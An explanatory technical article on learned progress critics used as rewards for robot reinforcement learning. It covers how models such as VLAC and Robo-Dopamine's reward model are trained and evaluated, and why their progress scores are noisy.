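# Learned progress critics as rewards in online reinforcement learning, and the problem of noisy success thresholds

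## What is a progress critic, and why use one as the reward?

A progress critic is a model that compares two camera images of a robot's workspace, usually alongside a written instruction, and scores how far the task has advanced between them. Researchers use these scores as the reward when they train robots by trial and error and have no dependable signal of success. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such critic, VLAC, on physical robot arms. *EVOLVE-VLA* (Bai, Gao and Shou, 2025) then used VLAC as the reward for training in simulation, without the simulator's own success signal. The scores are quite noisy, and much of the engineering around them is meant to cope with that noise.

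A robot arm at a table, with a camera facing it, might be instructed to put a tin and a carton in a basket. The model that chooses the arm's movements is called the *policy*. In recent work, the policy is often a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which maps the camera image and the instruction (and sometimes readings from the arm's joints) to motor commands. In the format described in *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a typical command has seven numbers, six for the change in the gripper's position and angle and one for how far it opens. The policy outputs a short sequence of commands, the arm executes them, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or time runs out. The whole attempt is called a *rollout*.

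VLA models learn mostly by imitation. People steer the arm through the task, sometimes hundreds of times, and the model learns to reproduce their movements. Bai and colleagues saw policies trained only this way miss a grasp and then carry on with the rest of the motion as if the object were in the gripper. Online reinforcement learning adds practice, in which the policy attempts the task many times with some randomness in its choice of actions. Each attempt, or rollout, receives a number called the *reward*. "Online" means that the rollouts come from the current policy rather than a stored data set. The training algorithm makes the actions in better-rewarded rollouts more probable and those in worse-rewarded ones less probable, so what the policy learns depends on how the reward is computed.

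### Rewards with and without a simulator

The reward is easy to compute in a simulator because the program that draws the scene also stores the coordinates of every object. A short rule can therefore check whether the tin and the carton are both inside the basket. This true success signal is called the *oracle reward*. Li and colleagues use its simplest form, which is 1 for a rollout that completes the task and 0 otherwise.

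A robot in someone's kitchen has camera images and joint readings but no list of object coordinates, so it needs some way to judge from those whether an attempt succeeded. A person can watch and label every attempt, which is slow, or an engineer can build a detector for one task and then another for the next. Zhai and colleagues call this task-by-task work one of the persistent obstacles to reinforcement learning on physical robots.

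A success-only reward has another weakness, which remains even when the oracle is perfect. Suppose the arm drops the tin in the basket and then fumbles the carton, while in another rollout it never touches either object. Both rollouts earn 0. How much this loses depends on the training algorithm, and the one that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that came to robotics from language models. GRPO runs a group of rollouts of the same task from the same starting state and compares each with the rest. The result of the comparison is the *advantage*:

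$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The update makes a rollout's actions more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The magnitude of the advantage determines the strength of the update, and clipping limits how far one update can move the policy.

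If four rollouts receive rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update discourages both failures equally and encourages both successes equally. If a progress critic instead scores four rollouts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.27, which gives advantages of about −1.30, −0.56, +0.56 and +1.30. The update now distinguishes between the two weaker attempts and between the two stronger ones. (Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which shrinks all four advantages by the same factor.) Because of the division by the standard deviation, only the relative spacing of the rewards matters, so multiplying every score by ten would leave the advantages unchanged.

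The difference matters most when all four rollouts fail. With rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the critic had scored the same failures at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the advantages would be about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60, and the update would favor the actions in the rollout that got the tin into the basket. A reward that grades failures like this is called *dense*, and one that arrives only with success is called *sparse*. Li and colleagues discard the groups with no successes or no failures and sample again until every group in the batch has both. Every group then contributes to the update, but this requires extra rollouts and cannot help a policy that never succeeds.

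In their experiments, reinforcement learning with a success-only reward did not help when the starting policy never succeeded. On five tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, a policy without demonstrations of the tasks had a 0% success rate both before and after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations, the average rose from 7.3% to 25.4%. The same reward worked much better on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long table-top tasks in simulation, where a policy with one demonstration per task went from 17.3% to 91.7%.

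A rough calculation reconciles these figures. Li and colleagues sample eight rollouts per group. If each rollout succeeds independently 17.3% of the time, nearly four in five groups contain at least one success to learn from. On the RoboTwin task of picking up two bottles, the policy with 100 demonstrations started at a 1.2% success rate, at which only about one group in eleven contains a success. Its success rate rose only to 4.3%.

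Other robot studies are consistent with this. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) uses a sparse success reward and credits the policy's strong imitation training for making that reward workable. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a policy without initial imitation training on a simulated pick-and-place task stayed near zero success after several million steps of interaction, even though its reinforcement learning included an imitation term based on demonstrations. The case for a progress reward is therefore strongest where the policy starts with close to zero success, or where no oracle exists. However, Bai and colleagues report that one policy rose from 0% to 20.8% on a set of tasks for which it had no demonstrations. That result came from a different benchmark than the RoboTwin failures, so the two are not a controlled comparison.

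A sparse reward may also leave the policy freer to find solutions that the demonstrations don't show. In one RoboTwin task, the demonstrations show the arm grasping a can, lifting it and setting it down beside a pot. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues attribute this to the success-only reward, which is the same for any route that ends in the right place. A progress score also depends on the route. A critic trained on ordinary demonstrations might give a low score to an odd but effective movement partway through the task, which would discourage the policy from using it.

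### What the critic compares

The critic compares two images and outputs a *pairwise score*, which is positive if the second image shows the task closer to completion than the first and negative if it shows the task further away. For example, the score should be positive if the first image shows both objects on the table and the second shows the tin in the basket. It should be negative if those images are swapped, or if the arm knocks the tin back out of the basket between the two images.

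The critic compares the current image with a *reference frame*, and the choice of reference frame determines what the score measures. If the reference is the initial image, the score measures everything the rollout has achieved so far. The simplest version of EVOLVE-VLA compares the first image with the last and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If the reference is the previous image, the score measures only what the latest movement gained or lost. Bai and colleagues also use a compromise, the *milestone*, an image stored at regular intervals during the rollout, for example every 64 time steps. The critic compares the current image with the latest milestone, so the two are never very far apart in time. The reference can also be a goal image, such as a picture of the basket with both objects already inside. The score then measures how much remains to be done, but somebody has to supply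 the picture or use an image generator to create it.

Other models score a single image without a reference. *ProgVLA* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds small "progress heads" to a policy, which use the current observation and the instruction to predict how close the end is. The training target is 1 minus the number of remaining steps divided by 500, with a floor of zero, so a moment 100 steps before the end of a demonstration counts as 0.8. Such a model has to place a single scene on an absolute scale, whereas a pairwise critic only has to judge a difference. *ProgVLA* uses its scores to give some moments of the demonstrations more weight during imitation, not as a reward for practice.

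The word "critic" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy and the critic is a *value network*, which predicts how much reward the current policy will still collect from the current state. Suppose the tin is in the basket and the carton is on the table. A progress critic should rate this as roughly half done, whatever the policy is like. A value network should give it a low value if the current policy always drops cartons, and a higher one once the policy has learned to hold them. The progress critic produces the rewards that the value network forecasts. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on which GRPO is based, learns a value network and measures each action against its forecast, while GRPO uses the group's mean instead. Zhai and colleagues train with PPO, so they use both kinds of critic. VLAC computes the rewards, and a separate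 network, which they call the "normal critic", forecasts them.

A value network can closely resemble a progress critic. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, gives a reward of −1 for each step of a rollout until success and adds a large penalty for failure. Its value network predicts the negative number of steps left until success, rescaled to run from −1 to 0, so its output rises as the task nears completion. But the network learns from rollouts labeled as successes or failures, and a progress critic has to replace those labels.

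### Three jobs for one score

A progress score can be used to rate a whole rollout, rate a single step, or end the rollout. Bai and colleagues use it to rate the whole rollout. Each rollout gets a single reward between 0 and 1, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every action in it. This is simple but rather imprecise, because an arm that places a tin neatly and then knocks over a carton gets the same advantage for both movements.

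Zhai and colleagues use the critic's score for the change from one step to the next as the reward for that step, and PPO estimates which actions led to later gains. Rewards and penalties come sooner after the movements that caused them, but the critic must score small changes correctly at every step.

Using a critic to stop a rollout changes what happens in the rollout as well as how it is scored. EVOLVE-VLA checks the progress estimate at intervals and ends the attempt once the estimate passes a threshold; otherwise the arm continues until the time limit. Zhai and colleagues use VLAC's progress score only for the reward, and prompt VLAC with a separate yes-or-no question about whether the robot has finished. The stop signal has the least room for error. Bai and colleagues point out that averaging during training can reduce noise in the rewards, while a single false alarm cuts off an entire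 attempt. When the same score determines both the reward and when to stop, a mistake affects both. For example, if the estimate jumps to 95% with only the tin in the basket, the rollout ends with a high reward and the policy gets no practice with the carton.

### Earlier visual rewards

Researchers rewarded robots based on camera images before pairwise critics existed. Some used CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in a shared numerical space, and took the similarity between the current image and the instruction as the reward. RoboCLIP instead compared a video of the whole rollout with a demonstration video or a text. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) noted in *RL-VLM-F* that these rewards were noisy, and researchers often had to fine-tune the models for each task. Others had a large vision-language model such as GPT-4V score each image from 0 to 1. These scores were also inconsistent,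 so Wang and colleagues asked the easier question of which of two images was closer to the goal, and trained a reward model on the answers. Generative Value Learning, as Kim and colleagues summarize it, had a vision-language model estimate progress by ordering the shuffled frames of a rollout. Some researchers trained image embeddings on the time order of videos, which gave smoother rewards, but Zhai and colleagues judged that they transferred poorly to new settings. VLAC also compares two images, but trains a vision-language model to output the difference directly as a signed number.

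## How does a critic learn to score one image against another?

VLAC is a retrained version of InternVL, a model that takes images and text and generates text. Zhai and colleagues made it in two sizes, with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Given the two images, the instruction and a fixed prompt, the model generates the pairwise score as text. Other prompts make it generate the yes-or-no answer on completion or a movement command for the arm, so the same network can serve as critic or policy. In the experiments on physical arms, a 2-billion-parameter copy chose the movements and an 8-billion-parameter copy scored them.

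Scoring millions of image pairs by hand would take far too long, so VLAC's training labels come from the timing of videos. Zhai and colleagues use videos of successful demonstrations and assume that the task advances as time passes. Suppose a video has $T$ frames, the reference frame is frame $i$, and the other image comes $\Delta t$ frames later. The label for the pair is

$$c_{i,\,i+\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

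The label's denominator is the number of frames left after the reference frame. In a 100-frame video, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the label is 40/80 = 0.5. Going from frame 90 to frame 95 is also labeled 0.5, because it covers five of the remaining ten. A score of 0.5 therefore means "half of what was left", and converting it to a completion percentage requires knowing the reference frame's position. If the reference frame is at 20%, a score of 0.5 means the task is 60% complete.

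Trimming the start of a video doesn't change these labels, because $i$ and $T$ shrink by the same amount. Zhai and colleagues consider this an advantage, since data sets differ in where their recordings begin. The labels do depend on where the video ends. If the camera runs for 20 frames after the task is complete, the same move from frame 20 to frame 60 gets a label of 40/100, or 0.4.

Time is also a crude measure of progress. A demonstrator might spend four seconds aligning the gripper with a carton and half a second closing the gripper. The alignment then gets eight times as much credit as the grasp, although the rest of the task depends on the grasp.

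### Building the training pairs

Some of VLAC's data preparation compensates for weaknesses in the time assumption. For instance, demonstrators make no progress while they pause, so Zhai and colleagues set the label to zero if two frames differ by less than 1% in their pixels, however much time separates them. This rule handles pauses well, but it may also erase real progress. A gripper letting go of a small object might change very few pixels in a wide camera shot, and two images taken one full scrubbing stroke apart can look identical even though the object is now cleaner.

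The pairs come in groups of four. One contains a frame and the next sampled frame, about 0.2 seconds later, and another contains the same frame and a more distant one. The other two reverse the order of these pairs and have negative labels. Without the reversed pairs, almost every label would be positive, and the model could do fairly well by always treating the second image as the later one.

VLAC also learns what going backward looks like from reversed successes, since Zhai and colleagues describe every training trajectory as a successful and efficient execution. Played backward, a demonstration of the basket task shows the gripper lifting the tin out of the basket and setting it on the table. Real failures seldom look like that. The tin hits the rim and rolls away, or the gripper closes without grasping the tin and the arm keeps moving. A critic trained this way has to generalize from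 reversed demonstrations to these less orderly failures.

For 5% of the pairs, the instruction comes from a different video and the label is zero. This forces the model to use the instruction, because images that show progress on one task may show none on another. However, an instruction drawn at random will usually mention other objects, which makes the mismatch easy to spot. It is harder to tell "put the tin in the basket" from "put the tin beside the basket". *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that score robot behavior, tests the two kinds of mismatch separately. One test substitutes instructions from other tasks, and the other changes only the object, action, placement or constraint in the original instruction. Zhai and colleagues also train VLAC to generate the instruction from an early frame and a late one.

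The yes-or-no judgment of completion uses a single image and the instruction, and it has its own labels. Frames from the first 80% of a video count as unfinished and frames from the last 5% as finished. Frames in between get no label, because the moment of completion varies between recordings and is hard to determine. Each time, the training set takes one finished and one unfinished frame from the same video to keep the two answers balanced. Leaving out the uncertain frames avoids wrong labels, but it probably also removes many of the hardest cases, such as a carton hanging just above the basket.

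VLAC can also take a *reference demonstration*, a series of images of a robot or a person doing the task, as extra input together with the first image of the current attempt. The model's parameters stay the same. Researchers call this the "one-shot" setting, as opposed to "zero-shot", in which the model gets no demonstration.

The progress labels require no record of motor commands, so Zhai and colleagues could include ordinary video of people. The training data comprises over 3,000 hours of human activity, about 1,200 hours of public robot recordings and roughly 15 hours that they collected themselves. They drew 40 million samples from these and several image question-answering sets. Human video accounts for about 70% of the hours but only 14.6% of the training mixture. DROID, a varied collection of robot demonstrations from many institutions, has the largest share, at 30%. About 12% consists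 of general image-and-text tasks, including spot-the-difference exercises, which resemble the comparison a pairwise critic makes.

### The hop label

VLAC's formula divides the change in progress by the progress that remained, so a setback of a given size gets a more negative label the closer the task was to completion. If the arm knocks the tin out of the basket and progress falls from 90% to 50%, the change is −40 points and 10 points remained, so the label is −4. An equal fall from 50% to 10% gets only −0.8. If the reference frame is the last frame of the video, the denominator is zero and the label is undefined. Zhai and colleagues describe no limit on negative labels, although their training code may well apply one.

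Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, use a different denominator for backward changes. Their critic, the General Reward Model (GRM), learns to predict a quantity that they call a *hop*. If $\Phi(s_p)$ is the progress in the reference image and $\Phi(s_q)$ the progress in the other image, both between 0 and 1, the hop is

$$H(s_p,s_q)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\Phi(s_q)-\Phi(s_p)}{1-\Phi(s_p)} & \text{if the task advances}\\[2ex]\dfrac{\Phi(s_q)-\Phi(s_p)}{\Phi(s_p)} & \text{if it goes backward}\end{cases}$$

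Forward changes are still a share of the distance left, but backward changes are a share of the distance already covered, so the fall from 90% to 50% becomes −0.4/0.9, or about −0.44. The table applies both formulas to the same progress values.

| Change in progress | VLAC's formula | Hop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 90% to 95% | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 50% to 10% | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 90% to 50% | −4.00 | −0.44 |
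| 100% to 50% | undefined | −0.50 |

A hop always lies between −1, when all progress has been undone, and +1, when the task is complete. Tan and colleagues chose this form because they wanted to rebuild the overall progress from a chain of predictions. They considered having the model predict the plain difference in progress, but the errors would add up and could push the total below 0 or above 1. With hops, if the current estimate is $G$ and the next hop $H$ is positive, the new estimate is $G+H(1-G)$, which closes a fraction of the gap to 1. If $H$ is negative, the new estimate is $G(1+H)$, which removes a fraction of the current estimate. As long as $H$ stays between −1 and +1, the estimate stays between 0 and 1.

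VLAC's −4 also gives the correct result if the running estimate is correct, since 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5. But if earlier errors have left the estimate at 0.7 instead of 0.9, the same score gives 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5, which is meaningless as a completion level. The hop of −0.44 would give about 0.39, which is too low but still usable.

The hop has its own drawback if its raw scores are added up as rewards. When an arm moves an object back and forth between states at 80% and 90% completion, the forward hop is 0.1/0.2 = +0.5 and the backward hop is −0.1/0.9 ≈ −0.11. Each round trip would add about 0.39 in reward without bringing the task closer to completion. (VLAC's formula would give −1 for the return, for a net reward of −0.5.) Tan and colleagues avoid this by converting hops into overall progress before they compute the reward, so a round trip returns the estimate to its starting value.

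### Keyframes and extra cameras

Tan and colleagues also rely less on elapsed time to measure progress. People mark *keyframes* in each demonstration, the moments when one sub-task ends and the next begins. Tan and colleagues then sample the same number of images from each sub-task and increase progress by an equal amount from one sampled image to the next. Each sub-task therefore makes up an equal share of total progress, however long it took.

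Suppose a 400-frame demonstration of the basket task has four sub-tasks: fetching the tin (150 frames), placing it (50), fetching the carton (150) and placing that (50). Placing the tin counts for 12.5 percentage points of progress if progress is measured by elapsed time, but 25 if keyframes divide it equally among the sub-tasks. If 40 images are sampled, ten come from each sub-task. They are 15 frames apart during fetching and 5 frames apart during placing, so short but decisive movements get more training examples as well as more credit.

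Giving each sub-task an equal share of the progress is still a convention. One of the robot tasks requires inserting a battery and then flipping a switch to light a bulb. If annotators divide it into those two sub-tasks, flipping the switch counts as much as the far more delicate insertion. Annotators also have to mark all the keyframes, whereas VLAC's labels need only the length of the video.

Tan and colleagues sort candidate training pairs by hop into bins, for example 25 bins from −100% to +100%, and fill the bins evenly. Pairs drawn at random would mostly show small steps forward and rarely a large setback. Within each bin, they also vary the time between the two images, so that a large change in score sometimes spans a short interval and sometimes a long one. About another 5% of the samples are pairs with almost no change, labeled zero. The setbacks still come mainly from expert recordings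 played in reverse, as they do for VLAC, although they added some corner cases of their own.

The GRM also receives more images than VLAC. VLAC compares one front-camera image with another, and the robot's hand can easily hide the object in both. The GRM's full input has eight images: a front view and two wrist views from before the change, the same three views from after it, and front views of the start and end of a reference demonstration. A wrist camera can show whether the fingers are holding the carton, and the written prompt lets a failure visible in one view override the others. During training, Tan and colleagues randomly hide some of the views or reference images so that the model can handle a blocked or missing camera.

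The training set holds about 35 million samples from roughly 3,400 hours of video and more than 100,000 trajectories. Before the researchers added extra combinations of camera views, about 60% of the material came from physical robots, 26% from people and 13% from simulation. Training the 8-billion-parameter GRM took about two weeks on 128 high-end graphics processors. For each new task, Tan and colleagues fine-tune the model on a single human demonstration, whereas VLAC takes its reference demonstration as input and needs no further training.

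### Measuring whether the scores are in order

To compare critics across many robots, researchers need a test that does not require training a policy each time. The usual one is *value-order correlation* (VOC), introduced by Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, the paper behind Generative Value Learning. They take a video of an expert, have the model assign a progress value to each frame, and check whether the values rise in the same order as the frames. With $n$ frames and no tied values, the standard (Spearman) rank correlation is

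$$\mathrm{VOC}=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between frame $k$'s position in the video and its position when the frames are sorted by value. If five frames get the values 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the second and third are in the wrong order. Each is off by one place, so the sum is 2 and the VOC is 0.9. A perfect ordering gives 1, a perfectly reversed one gives −1, and random values give about 0.

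A pairwise critic doesn't assign values to single frames, so Zhai and colleagues first chain its scores. They start at zero and let each score close its share of the remaining gap, as in the 20%-to-60% example. They then add a second test, the value-reversed-order correlation (VROC), for which they play the video backward. The values should now fall, and VROC is high if they do. The harmonic mean of the two is

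$$\mathrm{VOC\text{-}F1}=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{VOC}\cdot\mathrm{VROC}}{\mathrm{VOC}+\mathrm{VROC}}$$

One of their results shows why the reversed test is useful. They trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter model without the large set of human videos and tested it on EgoDex, a collection of videos of human hands at work. Without a reference demonstration, its VOC was a respectable 0.58, but its VROC was −0.41. Its values tended to rise even when the videos ran backward. (The harmonic mean breaks down in such a case. It comes to about −2.8 here, although both correlations lie between −1 and 1.)

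Reference demonstrations usually help. On RT-1, a robot data set that VLAC had not trained on, one demonstration raised the 8-billion-parameter model's VOC from 0.71 to 0.91.

A low VOC can result from the critic or from the video. Ma and colleagues got an average of −0.01 on DROID using the general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they traced many of the poor results to bad camera angles and hidden objects. The 8-billion-parameter VLAC, which had trained on DROID, later reached 0.92 without a reference demonstration. The procedures differed, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but many of those videos evidently contain enough information to put the frames in order. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that tasks such as stirring and wiping are harder because similar images recur and have no unique order.

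### Why good ordering doesn't establish success detection

A critic can order the frames of every expert video correctly and still give the same scores to a failed attempt. Testing on expert videos would not detect this, because they all show successes.

When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini the frames of a video in their original order and asked for completion percentages, the percentages rose steadily for almost any video. VOC was therefore high for successes and failures alike, with nearly the same distribution for both. The model was following the order of the frames, and the quality of the attempt made little difference. To address this, they shuffled all the frames except the first, which serves as an anchor. The model then has to judge progress from the contents of each image.

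VLAC and the GRM take pairs of images as input instead of whole videos. Their training includes reversed pairs, so the order of the images in the prompt is a poor clue to progress, but they could still learn other shortcuts. For example, demonstrations of the basket task usually end with the gripper open and the arm pulled back. A critic that relied on the arm's position would put the frames of every expert video in roughly the right order, but it would also give a high final score to an attempt in which the arm dropped the carton beside the basket and then pulled back.

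A failed attempt can get a high VOC even from an accurate critic, because the measure gives the last frame no special weight. Suppose the values for ten frames rise from 0.1 to 0.9 over the first nine, and then the carton slips and the last value is 0.75. Sorting the frames by value moves only the last three, by one, one and two positions, so the VOC is still 0.96. Ma and colleagues tested VOC as a success detector, with shuffled frames and a cut-off of 0.5, on six simulated two-armed tasks in which the policy succeeded about half the time. It classified 71% of the attempts correctly, and 75% when the model also had one example, compared with about 50% for guessing.

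Zhai and colleagues tested VLAC on RoboFAC, a data set of successful and failed attempts. With a reference demonstration, the larger model had an average VOC-F1 of 0.89 on the successes and 0.44 on the failures, which they take as evidence of a strong ability to identify mistakes. The gap shows that the critic responds to something other than elapsed time, but we can't tell from these averages how much the two groups overlap. A failed attempt that goes well until the last second could easily score higher than a clumsy success.

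Tan and colleagues measured ordering and outcome judgments separately. With only one camera view, their 8-billion-parameter GRM had an average VOC of about 0.9 across seven data sets. It also sorted 180 real attempts at three tasks into successes, partial successes and failures, and got 83.9% right. Adding the other camera views raised the VOC by only about 0.05 but cut wrong judgments from 16.1% to 7.2%. The two tests used different videos, so the VOC cannot be converted into an error rate, but a small difference in ordering can accompany a large one in judging outcomes.

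In the same tests, the 2-billion-parameter VLAC had an average VOC between 0.24 and 0.33 and sorted 33.9% of the attempts correctly, about as many as guessing would. Both comparisons need some caution, because the GRM had trained on other trajectories from all seven data sets in the ordering test, while VLAC had trained on only two of the sets, and because the sorting test depended on fixed thresholds. An attempt counted as a success only if its final progress exceeded 0.8 and its average over the last third exceeded 0.6. A critic whose scores were in the right order but too low overall would fail this test and still have a perfect VOC.

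Liu and colleagues therefore treat VOC as one measure among several. Their *Cycle-VOC* plays a successful video forward and then backward as one continuous sequence, so the task is undone in the second half while time keeps advancing. A model that only raises its values with time scores 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, for an average of zero. They found that models with strong forward-progress scores can still respond poorly when a task goes backward. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 89.97 in their category for tracking progress over time and 12.77 in their category for failure and recovery. The categories combine different kinds of tests, so the size of that gap has no exact meaning.

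*Success Accuracy* measures how well a critic separates successful attempts from failed ones. For every pair of a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, it checks whether the success has the higher final score, which is the average over the last 2% of the video. The metric is the fraction of pairs where it does. This is closer to what matters for GRPO, which only compares rollouts of the same task. If a critic gave every success 0.5 and every failure 0.4, its Success Accuracy would be perfect, and GRPO would compute the same advantages as it would from an oracle reward. However, a rule that counts only scores above 0.8 as success would reject every attempt.

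## What makes its progress scores noisy?

Suppose a critic scores five nearly identical images of the basket task, all with the tin in the basket and the carton on the table, at 0.42, 0.55, 0.48, 0.61 and 0.44. The correct score is about 0.5, and so is the average of the five. These errors are random scatter. Now suppose the critic gives about 0.9 to every image in which the gripper holds the carton above the basket, however the light falls. That is a systematic error, and averaging more images only gives a more precise 0.9. The score for an image $x$ can be written as

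$$\hat p(x) = p(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $p(x)$ is the true progress, $b(x)$ is the systematic error for that kind of state, and $\varepsilon$ is the scatter. If the scatter has standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging $n$ independent scores reduces it to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves $b(x)$ unchanged. Neighboring video frames are not independent, though. If the arm hides the carton in one frame, it probably hides it in the next, so averaging them helps less than the formula suggests.

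Scatter sometimes makes GRPO favor the worse rollout, but the mistakes differ each time, so much of the harm cancels over many updates and learning mainly slows down. A systematic error rewards the same wrong behavior every time, so the policy may learn that behavior, such as hovering with the carton. But a systematic error that raises every score in a group equally, say by 0.1, is harmless because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

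A single wrong score doesn't show whether the error is random or systematic. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, which graded attempts on a scale up to 5. It gave 5 to an attempt to pull out a drawer that stayed closed, and 2 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 when the robot was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. Telling the two kinds of error apart would require testing the model on many attempts that leave the drawer closed or the toy in the robot's grip.

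### Time labels and missing failures

VLAC labels progress by elapsed time, which works best when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. *ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot may spend many steps retrying a grasp or stuck in one stage. If a demonstration contains two missed grasps before a good one, the time labels give all three positive credit. A critic trained on many such videos could systematically score misses as progress.

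Their own labels for ProcVLM divide progress among sub-tasks and limit how much a sub-task's length affects its share. In the 400-frame demonstration of the basket task described earlier, fetching the tin would get 31.25% of the progress and placing it 18.75%, compared with 37.5% and 12.5% by time alone. Within a sub-task, progress follows the amount of visual change. Standing still therefore earns no credit, but by the formula, the arm's movement during a missed grasp still counts as progress. A large vision-language model finds the sub-tasks, which adds more errors. When Feng and colleagues checked 92,465 of the annotated videos by hand, 49% passed. The check was strict, rejecting any video with even one wrong description or a boundary more than a second off.

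The time assumption may also affect how critics treat necessary detours, such as pulling the gripper back to get a better grip. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, note that a score based on visual distance to the goal may read the retreat as a setback, while a time-based score may credit it whether or not it helps. They tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of physical robots, with labels for which task conditions held at each moment. Scores within a video followed the course of the execution more closely than the actual state of the task. (The group includes Bai and Shou, who also built EVOLVE-VLA.)

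Training sets also contain few real failures to supplement the reversed successes. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded a data set specifically to include errors and recoveries. Yet its parcel-handling half has only 461 frames marked as errors, against 584,348 with stage labels. The other half, in which a robot scans and stores medicine bottles, has 22,002 error frames, but every episode in both halves ends in success.

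In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured what failures add. They trained policies on eight simulated kitchen tasks, such as moving an object from the counter to a cabinet, and ran them repeatedly from the same 30 starting arrangements to get both successes and failures. Their critic compares two images and picks the one that shows more progress, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. Some pairs come from a few steps apart in one successful rollout, and the later image is the correct answer. Other pairs come from the same time step in a success and a failure with the same starting arrangement, and the image from the success is correct.

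On held-out rollouts, the general-purpose model Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time. ROVER, which prompts a vision-language model to split a video into sub-tasks and estimate progress, reached 72.1%. ProgressLM, a progress model that Sudhakar and colleagues fine-tuned on data from the same tasks, reached 61.0%. Their own critic reached 93.6%, and a version that learned only from successes reached 88.6%. The success-only version had a 26% drop in accuracy on pairs of a success and a failure. Pairs from a single successful rollout, which test ordering, apparently raise its average. In a trial on a physical arm, the full critic chose among candidate movements for picking up a Lego brick, and the arm succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts. It succeeded in 12 with the success-only critic and 11 with no critic. The full critic again did better than the success-only one, but these counts are too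 small to settle much.

The labels for matched pairs are also somewhat noisy. At the first time step, the success and the failure look the same, and a failed rollout may well be ahead until it drops the object. If the test pairs follow the same rule as the training pairs, even a perfect critic would get some of them wrong. The comparison also favors the learned critic, because Gemini 3 and ROVER were not trained on this policy's failures. On a separate set of eight physical-robot tasks with human-labeled outcomes, the full critic again led, with 90.0% against 62.9% for ROVER.

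### Small details and misleading images

A gripper that is misaligned by 1 mm can look almost exactly like one that is about to succeed. Sudhakar and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the time between the two images being compared. Earlier methods averaged 73% accuracy when the images were more than seven seconds apart, but only 56%, barely better than guessing, when they were one to five seconds apart. The team's own critic lost only 2%, so the images contain the necessary detail but the earlier methods fail to use it.

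Training can't help when the image lacks the necessary detail. When the arm blocks the view of the carton, the critic has to infer the carton's position, and an inference based on the arm's usual path will probably be biased toward success. Liang and colleagues tested this with recordings from up to three cameras, labeling whether each view was sufficient to judge the task. None of the 27 models indicated when the decisive view was missing, so a training algorithm can't identify which scores to ignore.

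Changes in the background can also alter the score while the task itself advances. *MARVL* (2026) analyzes this for rewards based on the similarity between an image and a description of the goal. Such rewards compare the directions of two lists of numbers, or vectors. Part of the image's vector points toward the goal, and the rest comes from everything else in the scene. If these parts have lengths $c$ and $N$ and are at right angles, the similarity is

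$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+N^2}}$$

Suppose the robot's progress raises $c$ from 0.5 to 0.6, and someone putting a few cups on the table raises $N$ from 0.5 to 0.8. The similarity falls from 0.71 to 0.60, so the robot loses reward even though its movement was useful. VLAC doesn't use this formula, but it may have related weaknesses. When Zhai and colleagues used VLAC as a policy under flashing colored lights, its average success rate fell from 75% to 57%. This is only indirect evidence, because the test measured the robot's movements rather than the critic's scores.

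Sometimes two stages of a task look nearly the same. In the bottle task, the gripper holds the bottle in front of the camera both just before and just after the scan. Suppose those moments are at 30% and 60% progress and the image doesn't show which one it is. A model that minimizes squared error will predict the average, 45%, which is wrong in both cases. Wang, Niu and colleagues describe this problem and the opposite one, where a model that always picks the most likely stage jumps between the two from one image to the next. The same ambiguity can therefore produce a systematic error or scatter, depending on how the model converts its uncertainty into a number. Comparing pairs of images doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because an image from before the scan and one from after it may show no visible change. The group's own model, REMORA, uses a memory of earlier frames to tell such stages apart.

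### Distant references and unfamiliar states

Short gaps can be hard to judge, but comparing every image with the first one instead gives the critic little extra information. All rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so their first images are nearly identical and don't show what happened in between. The critic then has to estimate progress almost entirely from the current image, much as a single-image model does. This is manageable with one tin and one carton, but harder in a long task with many intermediate arrangements, some of which look more advanced than they are.

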